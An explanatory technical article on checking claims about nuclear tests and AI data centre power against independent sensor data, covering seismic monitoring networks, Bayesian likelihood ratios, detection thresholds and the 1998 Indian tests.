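# Checking claims about distant explosions and computing against independent sensor data

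## What is being checked, and how a sensor reading counts for or against a claim

Governments and companies make claims about events and facilities that outsiders cannot visit, such as whether a nuclear test took place or how much power a new data centre draws. Remote verification means testing such a claim with instruments that the speaker does not control, including seismometers, air samplers, satellites and meters on an electricity grid. An analyst works out what the instruments should have recorded if the claim is true and what they should have recorded if something else happened, then compares both with the records.

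Most of the method comes from monitoring nuclear explosions. The United States built up its monitoring capacity before any treaty limited testing, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). A worldwide network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), now does similar work for all countries that signed the nuclear test ban. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified, according to CTBTO (2026), which runs the network. Outside monitoring of computing is much newer. Analysts already estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images, but much of the literature on hidden data centres and AI chip use consists of proposals rather than measurements.

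### Four kinds of claim

A party that says it acted often announces a time and a place. In the Embassy of India's press release *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998), India announced that it had carried out two more "sub-kiloton" tests at its Pokharan range at 12:21 pm on 13 May 1998. An explosion's yield is its energy, measured here in kilotons, and one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Indian officials gave yields for the two devices totalling 0.8 kilotons. Anyone with a good seismometer in range could use the stated time, place and yield to check the claim.

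Some claims are accusations by one party against another. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Accusers often withhold evidence, so an outsider may have to test the accusation with less detail than the accuser had.

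China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, denied the accusation in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). He cited the CTBTO's statement that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Denials are hard to check because the evidence for them is mostly that instruments recorded nothing, which would also happen if an explosion were too small to detect.

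The last kind of claim is a declared quantity. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company xAI's data centre in Memphis, was the industry's first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other sources that the site's computing equipment could draw 239 megawatts in January, about a quarter of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the figure at 946 megawatts by mid-June.

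That gap is partly due to ambiguous wording. "Gigawatt-scale" can refer to the power of the chips, of the whole site including cooling, or of the capacity that the company plans to reach. Epoch AI met the same problem in a share-offering document, in which the owner listed about 110,000 processors and "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI took the phrase to mean the power of the processor servers alone, which is less than the IT power (everything the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other overhead). Anyone comparing a claim with a reading must first convert the claim into a quantity that an instrument could measure.

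### What the instruments record

For explosions, the choice of instrument depends on where the explosion happens and what its signal travels through. Seismometers record ground motion from waves that pass through the earth, and they are the main instruments for underground tests. Hydrophones record pressure waves in the sea. Infrasound detectors record sound below about 20 hertz, which is too low to hear and can cross thousands of kilometres of air. Radionuclide stations collect air and measure the radioactive particles and gases in it. Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere, its electromagnetic pulse and, for an explosion in space, its radiation. National governments run these satellite detectors, and the IMS has none. Other satellites take images of the test site. Rodgers and Bermudez used such images to examine the American accusation in *Satellite Imagery Analysis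 of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

No instrument on this list is enough to answer every question. The National Research Council separates four: whether an event happened, where it happened, whether it was an explosion or natural, and, as the fourth, how large it was, whether it was nuclear and who did it. Seismometers are good for answering the first three. They cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from an equally large chemical one, so analysts look for fission products in the air, but rock can trap those products underground. India stated in 1998 that its tests were "fully contained with no release of radioactivity". If that is right, we would expect clean air over Pokharan, and finding it counts neither for nor against the tests.

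For computing the list is shorter and the signals are less distinctive.

- Electrical power: grid data or meters record how much electricity a site draws. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers both passive collection, where a state obtains another's grid data by espionage, and active collection with measuring devices.
- Heat: infrared cameras on satellites or aircraft record the temperature of roofs and cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data centre may show up because its temperature stays in a narrow range all day.
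- Imagery: cameras record buildings, cooling units, turbines and power lines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such pictures as a check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.
- Network signals: a server at a known place can record how long a chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away the chip can be. Someone with access to the chip may be able to fake its location.

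Computing has no equivalent of fission products. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and analysts may even confuse data centres with other industrial buildings unless the cooling equipment identifies them. But a data centre stays in place for years, so an analyst can order another image if cloud spoils the first. Nobody can record an explosion again, because it is over in a fraction of a second.

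### Comparing rival explanations

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its test site. According to press reports, American satellites had also detected activity at the site on 14 and 16 August that looked just like preparations for a nuclear test. Four days later the American Secretary of State sent Moscow a formal protest about a probable nuclear explosion. In *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998) reanalysed the data and concluded that the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 130 kilometres from the test site. They were arguing for the test ban, which the false alarm had made harder to defend, but anyone could obtain the recordings they relied on.

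There were two possible explanations at the time. Russia might have set off a nuclear device at the site, or an earthquake might have happened offshore while the site's staff prepared a permitted experiment, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction. Preparations for a nuclear test and for this kind of experiment are nearly identical, so the satellite pictures fit both explanations about equally well.

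The first seismic reading had the same weakness. Earthquakes and explosions send out fast compressional waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves), and the lag between them gives the distance to the source, at roughly 8 kilometres for each second. Analysts compared the lag at a station in Lahti, Finland, with the lag from a 1990 Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya and found them almost the same. But the test site and the earthquake are nearly the same distance from Lahti, so either explanation would have produced that lag.

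At Kevo, another Finnish station, the new event's lag differed from that of the 1990 test by enough to put the new event at least 80 kilometres from the test site. Its S waves were also too large, relative to its P waves, for an explosion. The Kevo data were open to everyone, but the American analysts had left them out because the station was not part of their monitoring system.

Bayes' rule turns this kind of comparison into arithmetic. Write C for the claim and R for a rival explanation. Then

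P(C | data) / P(R | data) = [P(data | C) / P(data | R)] × [P(C) / P(R)]

The last fraction is the odds on the claim before the data came in, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The fraction in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the readings if the claim is true divided by their probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds on the claim by ten, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. The Lahti lag had a ratio close to 1, so it should have left the odds almost unchanged, however well it matched a nuclear test.

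This only works if the rival explanation is specific. The analyst can calculate the denominator for "It was an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 in the Kara Sea", but not for "It was not a nuclear test", which gives no value for the lag at Kevo. If several rivals remain, the analyst calculates the probability of the readings under each and averages them, giving more weight to the more plausible rivals. The dangerous error is leaving out the true explanation, because the claim can then seem well supported just because the listed rivals fit the readings poorly.

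Sometimes nobody can model the rival explanation. The automatic software that searches IMS data produces many false events by joining unrelated signals, and Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, found no natural physical model for these varied errors. They modelled only the genuine events, scored how well each candidate fitted that model, and then trained a classifier on past candidates that human experts had accepted or rejected. A long record of labelled cases can therefore replace a model of the rival. IMS analysts have such a record, with hundreds of thousands of events, but nothing comparable exists for hidden data centres.

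The numerator also needs a model. *Analysis and Optimization of Seismic Monitoring Networks with Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design* (2024) describes a model of each station's probability of detecting an event of a given magnitude and location, based on historical data where possible. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) models the recorded waveforms themselves, so that one calculation uses both the arrival times and the shape of the signal.

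### Base rates and false alarms

The odds before the data came in matter as much as the likelihood ratio, and for nuclear tests they are usually very low. According to Physics World, an analysis by Barker and colleagues noted that the monitoring system had recognised the Indian and Pakistani explosions of 11, 28 and 30 May 1998 among 70,000 seismic events. Suppose a screening test flags 99% of nuclear explosions and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 99. These figures are invented and generous. Applied to those 70,000 events, the test should flag all three explosions and also about 700 earthquakes and mine blasts, so a flagged event has less than one chance in 200 of being nuclear. Tests have since become even rarer, with none declared or detected since 3 September 2017, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026).

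An analyst may still be right to look at all 700. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), from a quite different field, sets out the standard rule for acting on a likelihood ratio. If correct decisions cost nothing, one should act when the ratio exceeds

[P(R) / P(C)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With three explosions in 70,000 events, the first bracket is about 23,000. If missing a nuclear test is a thousand times worse than wasting an analyst's morning, the threshold drops to about 23, and a ratio of 99 exceeds it. A false alarm does much more harm when the decision is whether to publicly accuse a government. If it does as much harm as a miss, the threshold goes back up to 23,000, so a reading that justifies a closer look can fall far short of justifying an accusation.

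Many false alarms combine signals that didn't come from the same event. IMS practice requires signals from at least three stations before an event counts as valid, but stray signals at three stations sometimes line up by chance. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) calculates how often this happens, assuming that stray signals arrive at random through the day. Suppose each station produces 100 stray signals a day and the software accepts an arrival within 2 seconds of the predicted time. Any one group of three stations then produces a false event at a chosen place about once in 470 days. But 45 stations make 14,190 groups of three, which together produce about 30 false events a day for that place. Real software discards most of these with further checks, but human experts still rejected more than 58% of the automatic events from 2013 to 2023 that Cohen and colleagues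 studied.

Better sensors do not solve this problem, and can make coincidences more common. Novaya Zemlya appears seismically quiet when a network detects only events above magnitude 4, but active when it detects events down to 2.5. Van der Vink and colleagues noted that instruments recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada Test Site on the day of the second American experiment of the permitted kind. An analyst who treats any tremor near a busy test site as suspicious will raise many false alarms.

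Base rates also carry a risk specific to treaty work, because a state that knew which regions the software tended to dismiss could test there. Cohen and colleagues deliberately kept location out of the final step of their classifier, even though it helps predict whether an event is genuine.

For computing, the starting odds are harder to set because nobody knows how many hidden facilities exist, but chip production provides a rough limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that of 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million are traceable to the company that owns them, and that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. A claim that someone is hiding a cluster of many more than a million chips therefore starts with very poor odds. The odds are better for a cluster of about 100,000 chips, although it would be difficult to conceal.

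### What a silent station is worth

A station is silent when it records nothing above its background, meaning the noise and unrelated signals that are always there. Whether silence counts against a claim depends on how probable silence would be if the claim were true.

India's announcement of 13 May 1998 is the best-documented case. No IMS station detected anything at the stated time. The closest useful instrument, at Nilore in Pakistan, was about 700 kilometres from the test site. Two days earlier it had recorded India's first round of tests with a signal hundreds of times larger than the noise. It recorded an earthquake in Java 17 minutes after the announced time on the 13th, so it was working that day. *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (1998), from the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, concludes with 90% confidence that any explosion at the site had a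 body-wave magnitude (mb, a logarithmic scale based on P waves) of no more than 2.4. By the usual rule of thumb, a 0.8-kiloton explosion in firm rock has a magnitude just under 4, which means a wave roughly thirty times larger than one at that limit.

With three stations needed for a detection, the same set of stations could reliably find an unannounced event only at about mb 3.5 or above. Because India had named the place and the minute, NORSAR could check the exact stretch of record where the waves should have been and rule out far smaller explosions.

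Other analysts estimated how large an explosion could have gone undetected and got somewhat different answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* gave an upper limit of 10 to 20 tonnes. Barker and colleagues' figure, as Physics World reported it, works out at about 32 tonnes. The estimates differ because of uncertainty about the ground. Later Indian press releases placed the explosion in "a sand dune", which matters because loose sand passes less energy into the surrounding rock. van der Vink and colleagues made what they called a generous allowance for this and arrived at 100 tonnes, still an eighth of the claimed total. A large underground cavity could have muffled the explosion much more, but they saw no sign that India had tried that. They concluded that India had overstated the tests or that others had misread its claim.

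The lack of a detection is much weaker evidence against a small explosion than against a large one. On 6 February 2026, CTBTO (2026) stated that its network, which can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the test alleged by the United States. Eleven days later, CTBTO reported two very small seismic events at that time, far below that level, but could not confidently determine their cause from its own data. The earlier statement is strong evidence against a test of several kilotons but weak evidence against one of a few tonnes, which the network would probably have missed.

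### Unknown conditions, and sensors that share them

The sand dune is an example of a general difficulty. The probability of a reading depends on the claim and also on conditions that nobody measured, such as the rock around the explosion or the winds between the explosion and the station. Call the conditions e. The analyst works out the probability of the data under each possible e and adds the results, weighted by how likely each e is:

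P(data | claim) = Σ P(data | claim, e) × P(e), summed over every e

Take an explosion in the air and an infrasound station some distance away. High-altitude wind is favourable with probability 0.6, and the station then detects the explosion with probability 0.95. With probability 0.4 the wind is unfavourable, and the chance of detection falls to 0.2. If the explosion really happened, the chance that the station is silent is

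0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.03 + 0.32 = 0.35

Ignoring false alarms, the station is certain to be silent if nothing happened, so the likelihood ratio is 0.35. This lowers the probability of a claim that started at even odds to about 26%.

Now add a second station with the same detection chances, also silent. It is tempting to multiply 0.35 by 0.35 and get 0.12. That would be correct if each station had its own wind. If they lie under the same wind, the multiplication has to happen inside each case, before the averaging:

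0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.80² = 0.0015 + 0.256 ≈ 0.26

The second station adds little evidence. If the explosion happened and the first station was silent, the wind was very probably unfavourable (0.32 out of 0.35, or 91%), so the second station would probably have missed the explosion too. The error grows quickly with the number of stations.

| Silent stations | Probability if the explosion happened, one shared wind | Figure obtained by assuming independence |
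|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.0053 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.000028 |

Ten stations detecting nothing is good evidence that no explosion happened, but the correct figure is about one in 23, which still leaves room for an explosion when conditions were bad for detection. The stations share an environment, so the same conditions can affect all of them. An analyst who assumed they were independent would treat the ten readings as near-proof that nothing happened.

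Checking the wind conditions or adding a sensor that does not depend on the wind would be more useful than adding a third infrasound station. If weather records show that the wind was favourable, the probability that two stations would both be silent if the claim were true is only 0.0025, so their silence is strong evidence against the claim. If the wind was unfavourable, the probability is 0.64 and the silence hardly matters. A seismometer does not depend on the wind. If it has a 0.65 chance of recording the explosion, the same as the average for one infrasound station, adding it to one such station lowers the probability of silence from 0.35 to 0.12, which adding a second infrasound station did not achieve.

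A state that wants to hide a test may wait for wind that hinders detection, or pick a site with poor coupling to the rock. If the weights P(e) reflect ordinary weather, the average then makes a lack of detection look like stronger evidence against a test than it is, so the analyst should put more weight on the conditions an evader would choose.

Seismologists often multiply probabilities across stations, with some justification. Cohen and colleagues score a candidate event by multiplying the detection probability of every station that recorded it and one minus the detection probability of every station that did not, along with terms for the measured arrival times and amplitudes. They acknowledge that stations may not be fully independent, but argue that an event's place, depth and size account for most of what stations have in common. When set to keep 95% of genuine events, their classifier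 rejected 35% of false ones using arrival times and amplitudes, and 59% when it also used which stations had detected the event.

They also assume that a station's downtime has nothing to do with the event. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but not when the station's owner is also the party under scrutiny. Pakistan's Nilore station stopped transmitting data two hours before the country's first nuclear test, on 28 May 1998. Seismic waves from the test reached many other stations, 65 of which contributed to the record, but a check that relied on Nilore alone would have found no signal. The gap in transmission was itself a hint that something was coming.

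Shared errors affect positive readings too, and they are easy to overlook in computing. Epoch AI estimates that in June 2026 Colossus 2 had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating equipment for about 900. Both figures fit the expansion the owner had described in its share-offering document, but these three pieces of evidence are not independent. The two estimates depend on equipment visible from above, and a company can install cooling and generators before the chips arrive, in which case both estimates are too high. The owner's disclosures are also among the sources for Epoch AI's timeline. A meter on the site's power supply would be a more independent check, because it records the power the machines draw rather than the power the site could support.

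## Finding a weak signal against the background

Ocean waves, wind, traffic and distant earthquakes keep the ground moving all the time. The smallest signal analysts can find in that motion depends on how they process the record.

### From ground motion to an alarm

Analysts first filter the sensor data. Ocean waves shake the ground most strongly over periods of several seconds, while the P waves of a distant explosion are easiest to see at around 1 to 2 hertz. A filter that keeps only frequencies in that higher range removes most of the noise and little of the signal. The best range also depends on distance, because rock absorbs high frequencies as a wave travels. Kitov (2026), in *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025*, searched for small aftershocks with five filters in parallel between 0.75 and 6 hertz and kept whichever gave the clearest signal.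 Hafemeister (2007), in *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, reports that seismologists used 14 to 18 hertz for small explosions in Sweden, only 142 kilometres from the sensors.

The standard detector then keeps two running averages of the size of the filtered motion, one over about a second and one over about a minute. It divides the short-term average by the long-term average and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a set level. Suppose the background averages 2 nanometres and a wave of 8 nanometres arrives. One second later the short-term average is 8, but the long-term average has risen only to 2.1, so the ratio rises from 1 to 3.8.

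Because the detector uses a ratio, it adjusts automatically to a station that is noisier by day than by night. But the signal also enters the long-term average, so a wave that builds up slowly raises the short-term and long-term averages together and may never trigger a detection. Software can limit how much of the signal enters the long-term average by freezing that average at the moment of detection. It can do little about a large earthquake, whose waves keep the background high long after the first arrival.

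Someone also has to choose the alarm level. The table below uses a simple model. Detector readings from noise alone follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the software checks the reading once a second. A weak signal raises the reading by 4 on average, and a stronger one raises it by 6.

| Alarm level | False alarms per day | Weak signals missed | Stronger signals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
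| 3 | 117 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 40 days | 84% | 16% |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 4 to 3 finds most of the weak signals but produces about forty times as many false alarms. Dozens of false alarms a day at each station are manageable, because the network accepts an event only when detections from several stations match. Reducing both missed signals and false alarms requires making the signal stand out more from the background, as arrays and waveform matching do.

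### Arrays

An array is a group of sensors at one site. IMS arrays typically have 9 to 25 sensors spread over several square kilometres. A passing wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, and the delays depend on the wave's direction and speed. Software shifts each record by the delay expected for a chosen direction, adds the records together, and runs the detector on the sum.

Adding the records of N sensors makes the signal N times larger. Noise that differs from sensor to sensor partly cancels and grows only by √N, so the signal gains a factor of √N over the noise. Sixteen sensors gain a factor of 4. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, so the array can detect events up to 0.6 magnitude units smaller than a single sensor could. The gain is smaller in practice because sensors too close together record the same noise, which adds up just as the signal does, and sensors too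 far apart record signals of different shapes.

Hafemeister reports calculations by Frode Ringdal and colleagues at NORSAR that agree with the square-root rule. For a 90% chance of detection with a false-alarm probability of one in a million, a single sensor needs a signal with five times the power of the noise, while a nine-sensor array needs one with half the power of the noise. That tenfold drop in power is roughly a threefold drop in amplitude, as the rule predicts for nine sensors (√9 = 3).

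Hafemeister also credits the Norwegian arrays with detection thresholds one magnitude unit below those of ordinary seismic networks. By the square-root rule, that improvement would take 100 sensors, but some of it probably comes from quiet sites and the use of higher frequencies.

### Matching a known waveform

The detector described so far responds to any burst of energy. Waveform cross-correlation looks for a burst with a particular shape. The analyst takes the recording of an earlier event as a template, slides it along the new record and calculates at each moment how well the two match. If s is the template and x is the record, the correlation coefficient at time t is

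CC(t) = Σ s(i) x(t+i) / √[Σ s(i)² × Σ x(t+i)²]

where the sums run over every sample i in the template. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match, and it stays near 0 for noise because the positive and negative products cancel. The cancelling works better with a longer template and a wider range of frequencies. A match can therefore stand out even where the signal is smaller than the noise and nobody could see it by eye.

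Kitov's search shows how analysts set the alarm level for such a detector. He computed a short-term to long-term ratio for the correlation coefficient itself, using windows of 0.6 and 60 seconds. On 27 July 2025, at an array in the western United States more than 6,000 kilometres from Kamchatka, most ratios were around 1.5, and higher ones were steadily rarer. Near 3, however, there were more than chance would produce. The extra ones came from real aftershocks, so an alarm level a little above 3 catches many of them without letting in much noise.

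The NORSAR group found that correlation lowers the detection threshold by 0.5 to 1 magnitude unit, on top of the gain from using an array. In one experiment, a template from a magnitude 3.5 earthquake detected events as small as magnitude 0.5 at a distance of 600 kilometres. In the Swedish trial, the arrays automatically detected all five one-ton chemical explosions in a year of data, with very few false alarms.

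The gain in routine work looks smaller. According to Kitov, when analysts reviewed event lists made by correlation in earlier studies, they found 50 to 100% more events that met the standard of the international bulletin. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so this increase corresponds to a threshold only 0.2 to 0.3 units lower. One likely reason the gain is smaller is that the bulletin requires clear signals at several stations, so a faint match at one array does not qualify.

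Correlation also needs a similar earlier event from nearly the same place. A seismogram's shape depends on the source and on every layer and boundary that the waves crossed. If the two events are more than one or two wavelengths apart, about 10 kilometres for waves of 1 hertz, their waves take different paths and the match weakens. A different type of source can also spoil the match. The method therefore works well for monitoring an old test site, where past explosions provide templates, but analysts have no template for a test at a new site.

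A match can also help explain an event that analysts have already found. Four hours after the disputed Kara Sea event of August 1997, arrays 1,280 and 2,320 kilometres away recorded a second event, of magnitude 2.5. Its waveforms closely matched those of the first in shape and timing, so the two came from the same place and the same kind of source, as an earthquake and its aftershock normally do. If the first had been an explosion, any small tremor from the rock settling afterwards should have produced different waveforms.

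### Grouping arrivals into events

A good station may record hundreds of signals in a day, many from local sources. Analysts use timing as the basic test of which signals at different stations came from the same event. They assume a place and time for the event, calculate when its waves should reach each station, and treat signals that fit those arrival times as candidates. Arrays also measure the direction and apparent speed of each wave, which rule out many coincidental matches.

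The International Data Centre in Vienna, where the CTBTO processes IMS data, has long used a program called Global Association to match signal arrivals to events. It divides the earth's surface into cells and collects the arrivals that an event in each cell could have caused. It then uses many hand-tuned rules to resolve cases where the same arrival fits two possible events.

Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed a Bayesian alternative called NET-VISA. *The Bayesian Approach to Association* gives the basic model in one line. Let X be the set of events, Y₁ the detections they caused, Y₂ the stray detections and Y everything the stations detected. Then

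P(X, Y₁, Y₂, Y) = P(X) × P(Y₁ | X) × P(Y₂) × I(Y = Y₁ + Y₂)

P(X) is the probability that those events happen, P(Y₁ | X) is the probability that they produce those detections, and P(Y₂) is the probability of the stray detections. The last term is 1 if every detection belongs to exactly one of the two groups, and 0 otherwise.

The program searches for the set of events that makes this product as large as possible. It proposes events from the detections, reassigns arrivals between events, adjusts the events' places and times, and deletes events with poor scores. An event's score compares the probability of its arrivals if the event was real with their probability if they were strays, so it works like the likelihood ratio used to test a claim. The score drops if a sensitive station close to the proposed event detected nothing.

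P(X) relies partly on a map of past earthquakes, so an explosion in a region with few earthquakes gets a lower score. The developers gave every location some probability, so an event in a region without earthquakes can still be detected. Location lowered the total score of North Korea's 2013 test by only 12.7, to 821.5. But many stations recorded that test clearly. An explosion that barely reached three stations would have a much lower total, and a similar penalty could matter.

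NET-VISA finds more real events than the older program, Global Association. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list included 86% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association's. More than half the events on each list had no counterpart in that bulletin, so the new program mainly reduced missed events and did much less to reduce false ones.

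The gain in the finished bulletins has been smaller, because analysts have used NET-VISA as a second check. Since January 2018 they have reviewed Global Association's list first and then the extra events that NET-VISA proposes. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared periods of 1,200 days before and after the change. Analysts saved 4.6% more events after it, or about seven more a day. Earthquake activity also varies, so the software may not account for all of the rise. Arora has reported a 10% gain for the reviewed bulletin, which leaves out events that do not meet its quality rules.

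Ali and colleagues recommended swapping the two programs so that analysts start from NET-VISA's list. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report that by September 2025 the data centre was adding NET-VISA events to its standard event lists. They were also preparing to train the model on five to ten years of data. The earlier practice of retraining it every week on the latest 60 days lets recent quirks of the network affect the results.

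### The smallest event a network can find

A network's detection threshold is usually the magnitude at which an event has a 90% chance of detection at three or more stations. To estimate it for a given place, an analyst starts with the noise at each station. If V is the noise amplitude, S the required ratio of signal to noise and N the number of sensors, the smallest detectable wave has amplitude

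A = S × V / √N

The analyst converts this into a magnitude with

mb = log₁₀(A / T) + C

where T is the wave's period and C corrects for the distance between the event and the station. This gives the smallest event that each station could detect at that place. If the four best stations could detect magnitudes 2.9, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.9, three of them would detect an event of 3.6, so the network's threshold there is 3.6. If one of the best three breaks down, the threshold rises to 3.9.

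Noise differs greatly between stations. An IMS station on the exposed Cook Islands has about 25 decibels more noise than stations at quiet sites in Germany and Antarctica. Its noise amplitude is about 18 times as large, so an event at the same distance must be 1.25 magnitude units larger to be detected.

A second method uses earthquake catalogues. According to National Research Council figures, about 21 events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each unit lower in magnitude. A catalogue that lists far fewer than 210 a day above magnitude 3 must be missing some. The catalogue is complete only down to the magnitude where its count starts to fall short of the expected number.

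In *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, Pennington and Price (2025) apply a related method to individual stations. They use earthquakes from 2004 to 2015 to calculate how often each station reported an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. Their method captures factors that noise calculations leave out, such as whether an analyst trusted a faint signal enough to record it. But it averages over many years, and it assumes that stations detect explosions about as well as earthquakes.

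In late 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data, the National Research Council put the detection threshold at magnitude 3.8 for the whole world and 3.4 for Europe, Asia and North Africa. For an explosion in hard rock, magnitude 3.4 corresponds to about 90 tonnes where the ground carries waves well and 220 tonnes where it does not. Magnitude 3.8 corresponds to 220 and 560 tonnes. The CTBTO said in 2026 that its network detects explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. That figure is therefore close to the worst case, and the network can detect much smaller explosions in many places.

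Thresholds are lowest near arrays. In *Continuous seismic threshold monitoring*, Ringdal and Kværna used three arrays in northern Europe and found a threshold below magnitude 0.5 within 300 kilometres of each array, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 in parts of the Norwegian and Barents Seas.

The threshold also changes through the day and the year. *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability* (Kværna, 2019) showed that background noise at some stations follows the seasons. Stations also sometimes lose power or their data links. Large earthquakes cause the sharpest changes, which a map of monthly averages does not show. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recalculates the threshold every ten seconds. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near Jan Mayen on 10 March 2025, the threshold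 at four former test sites rose significantly for about half an hour. The magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake that July and its aftershocks reduced the network's sensitivity for several hours.

A state with a device ready could in theory wait for a large earthquake and detonate it while the earthquake's waves were still passing, but it would have little time. When Ringdal and Kværna monitored the Novaya Zemlya test site for a week, the magnitude threshold exceeded 2.5 for only 43 minutes in total. Each of the 34 peaks in the threshold came from an event that other networks had located independently.

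When no signal is detected from a known place and time, the upper limit on the magnitude of any event there is usually below the network's detection threshold, by 0.5 to 1 magnitude unit (Kværna and Ringdal, 1998). The limit is lower because data from a single quiet, sensitive station can show that no large wave arrived. Kværna and colleagues have proposed adding such limits to the data centre's routine processing.

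### Detecting an event and identifying it

Once a network has detected an event, analysts have to work out whether it was an earthquake, a mine blast or a nuclear test. They can often tell from the location, because about 70% of detected events are under the oceans, where an explosion would also produce a distinctive sound in the water. They can also rule out a nuclear test if the event was more than 10 kilometres down, since nobody can set off a nuclear device that deep. But depth is hard to measure for small events. In the ten days between the two large Kamchatka earthquakes of July 2025, the international bulletin listed 640 events in the region. Only 18 had a reliable depth, and analysts assigned nearly all the others to the surface by default, so their listed depth cannot rule out an explosion.

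Identifying an event often takes a clearer signal than detecting it, especially in distant recordings, because the analyst must compare several kinds of wave and some are weaker than others. Closer in, one or two stations may record enough detail to identify a small explosion, even if too few stations detect it for the bulletin to include it. The National Research Council therefore expects the thresholds for detection and identification to be similar in many regions, but expects identification to be harder in places such as the Middle East, where the ground weakens S waves more than P waves. Under the test ban treaty, the CTBTO detects and locates events, and member states decide what they were.

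### India's tests of 13 May 1998

India's announcement let analysts calculate what the instrument at Nilore, about 700 kilometres away, should have recorded. For explosions in northern India, where the rock carries P waves well, the National Research Council relates magnitude to a yield Y in kilotons by

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

With Y = 0.8, the announced total, this gives a magnitude of about 4.4, somewhat higher than the usual rule of thumb gives. The waves should then have been nearly a hundred times larger than those from an explosion at NORSAR's limit of magnitude 2.4.

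The same kind of formula converts the limit into a yield. For very small explosions the Council replaces 0.75 with 1, which gives larger and therefore more cautious estimates. Magnitude 2.4 then corresponds to about 9 tonnes, or about 22 tonnes if the ground carries waves as poorly as it does in Nevada, where the constant is 4.05. Published upper limits of 10 to 20 tonnes fall within this range.

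Past experience suggests that a station at this distance would have recorded an explosion of the announced size. Western seismologists had reliable details of only 271 of the 340 underground Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, because they had relied on distant stations. After the Cold War, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards searched recordings made 500 to 1,500 kilometres from the site for the other 69. Hafemeister reports that 30 remained undetected or poorly documented. Of these, 15 had announced yields below one ton and 13 coincided with another test, so only two larger tests left no signal that the researchers could find. The old analogue records made detection harder, but the site made it easier because it transmits seismic waves well.

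India's later statement that the explosions took place in a sand dune is therefore a relevant reply. An American National Academy of Sciences panel, summarised by Hafemeister, allowed for a factor of about ten between hard rock and deep, dry sediment, which raises the limit from 9 tonnes to about 90. If the ground beyond the dune also carried waves as poorly as Nevada's, the limit rises to 220 tonnes, still just over a quarter of the announced yield.

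Firing the devices inside a large cavity could have hidden more. Hafemeister gives a maximum reduction factor of about 70 for waves of 1 hertz but only 12 at 10 hertz, and a station 700 kilometres away can record some of the higher frequencies. Reducing the apparent yield from 800 tonnes to 9 would take a factor of about 90. Under the Nevada assumption, a factor of 36 would be enough, which a cavity could achieve at 1 hertz but not at 10. Keeping such a cavity open in loose sand would also be very difficult.

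## Identifying and sizing an underground explosion

To identify an event and estimate its size, analysts work back from the recorded waves to how the source moved the rock around it.

An underground nuclear explosion pushes equally on all the walls of the cavity it creates, so it sends out P waves of about the same strength in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, and every part of the fault that breaks produces S waves. Most tests for telling explosions from earthquakes use this difference, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report to the US Congress.

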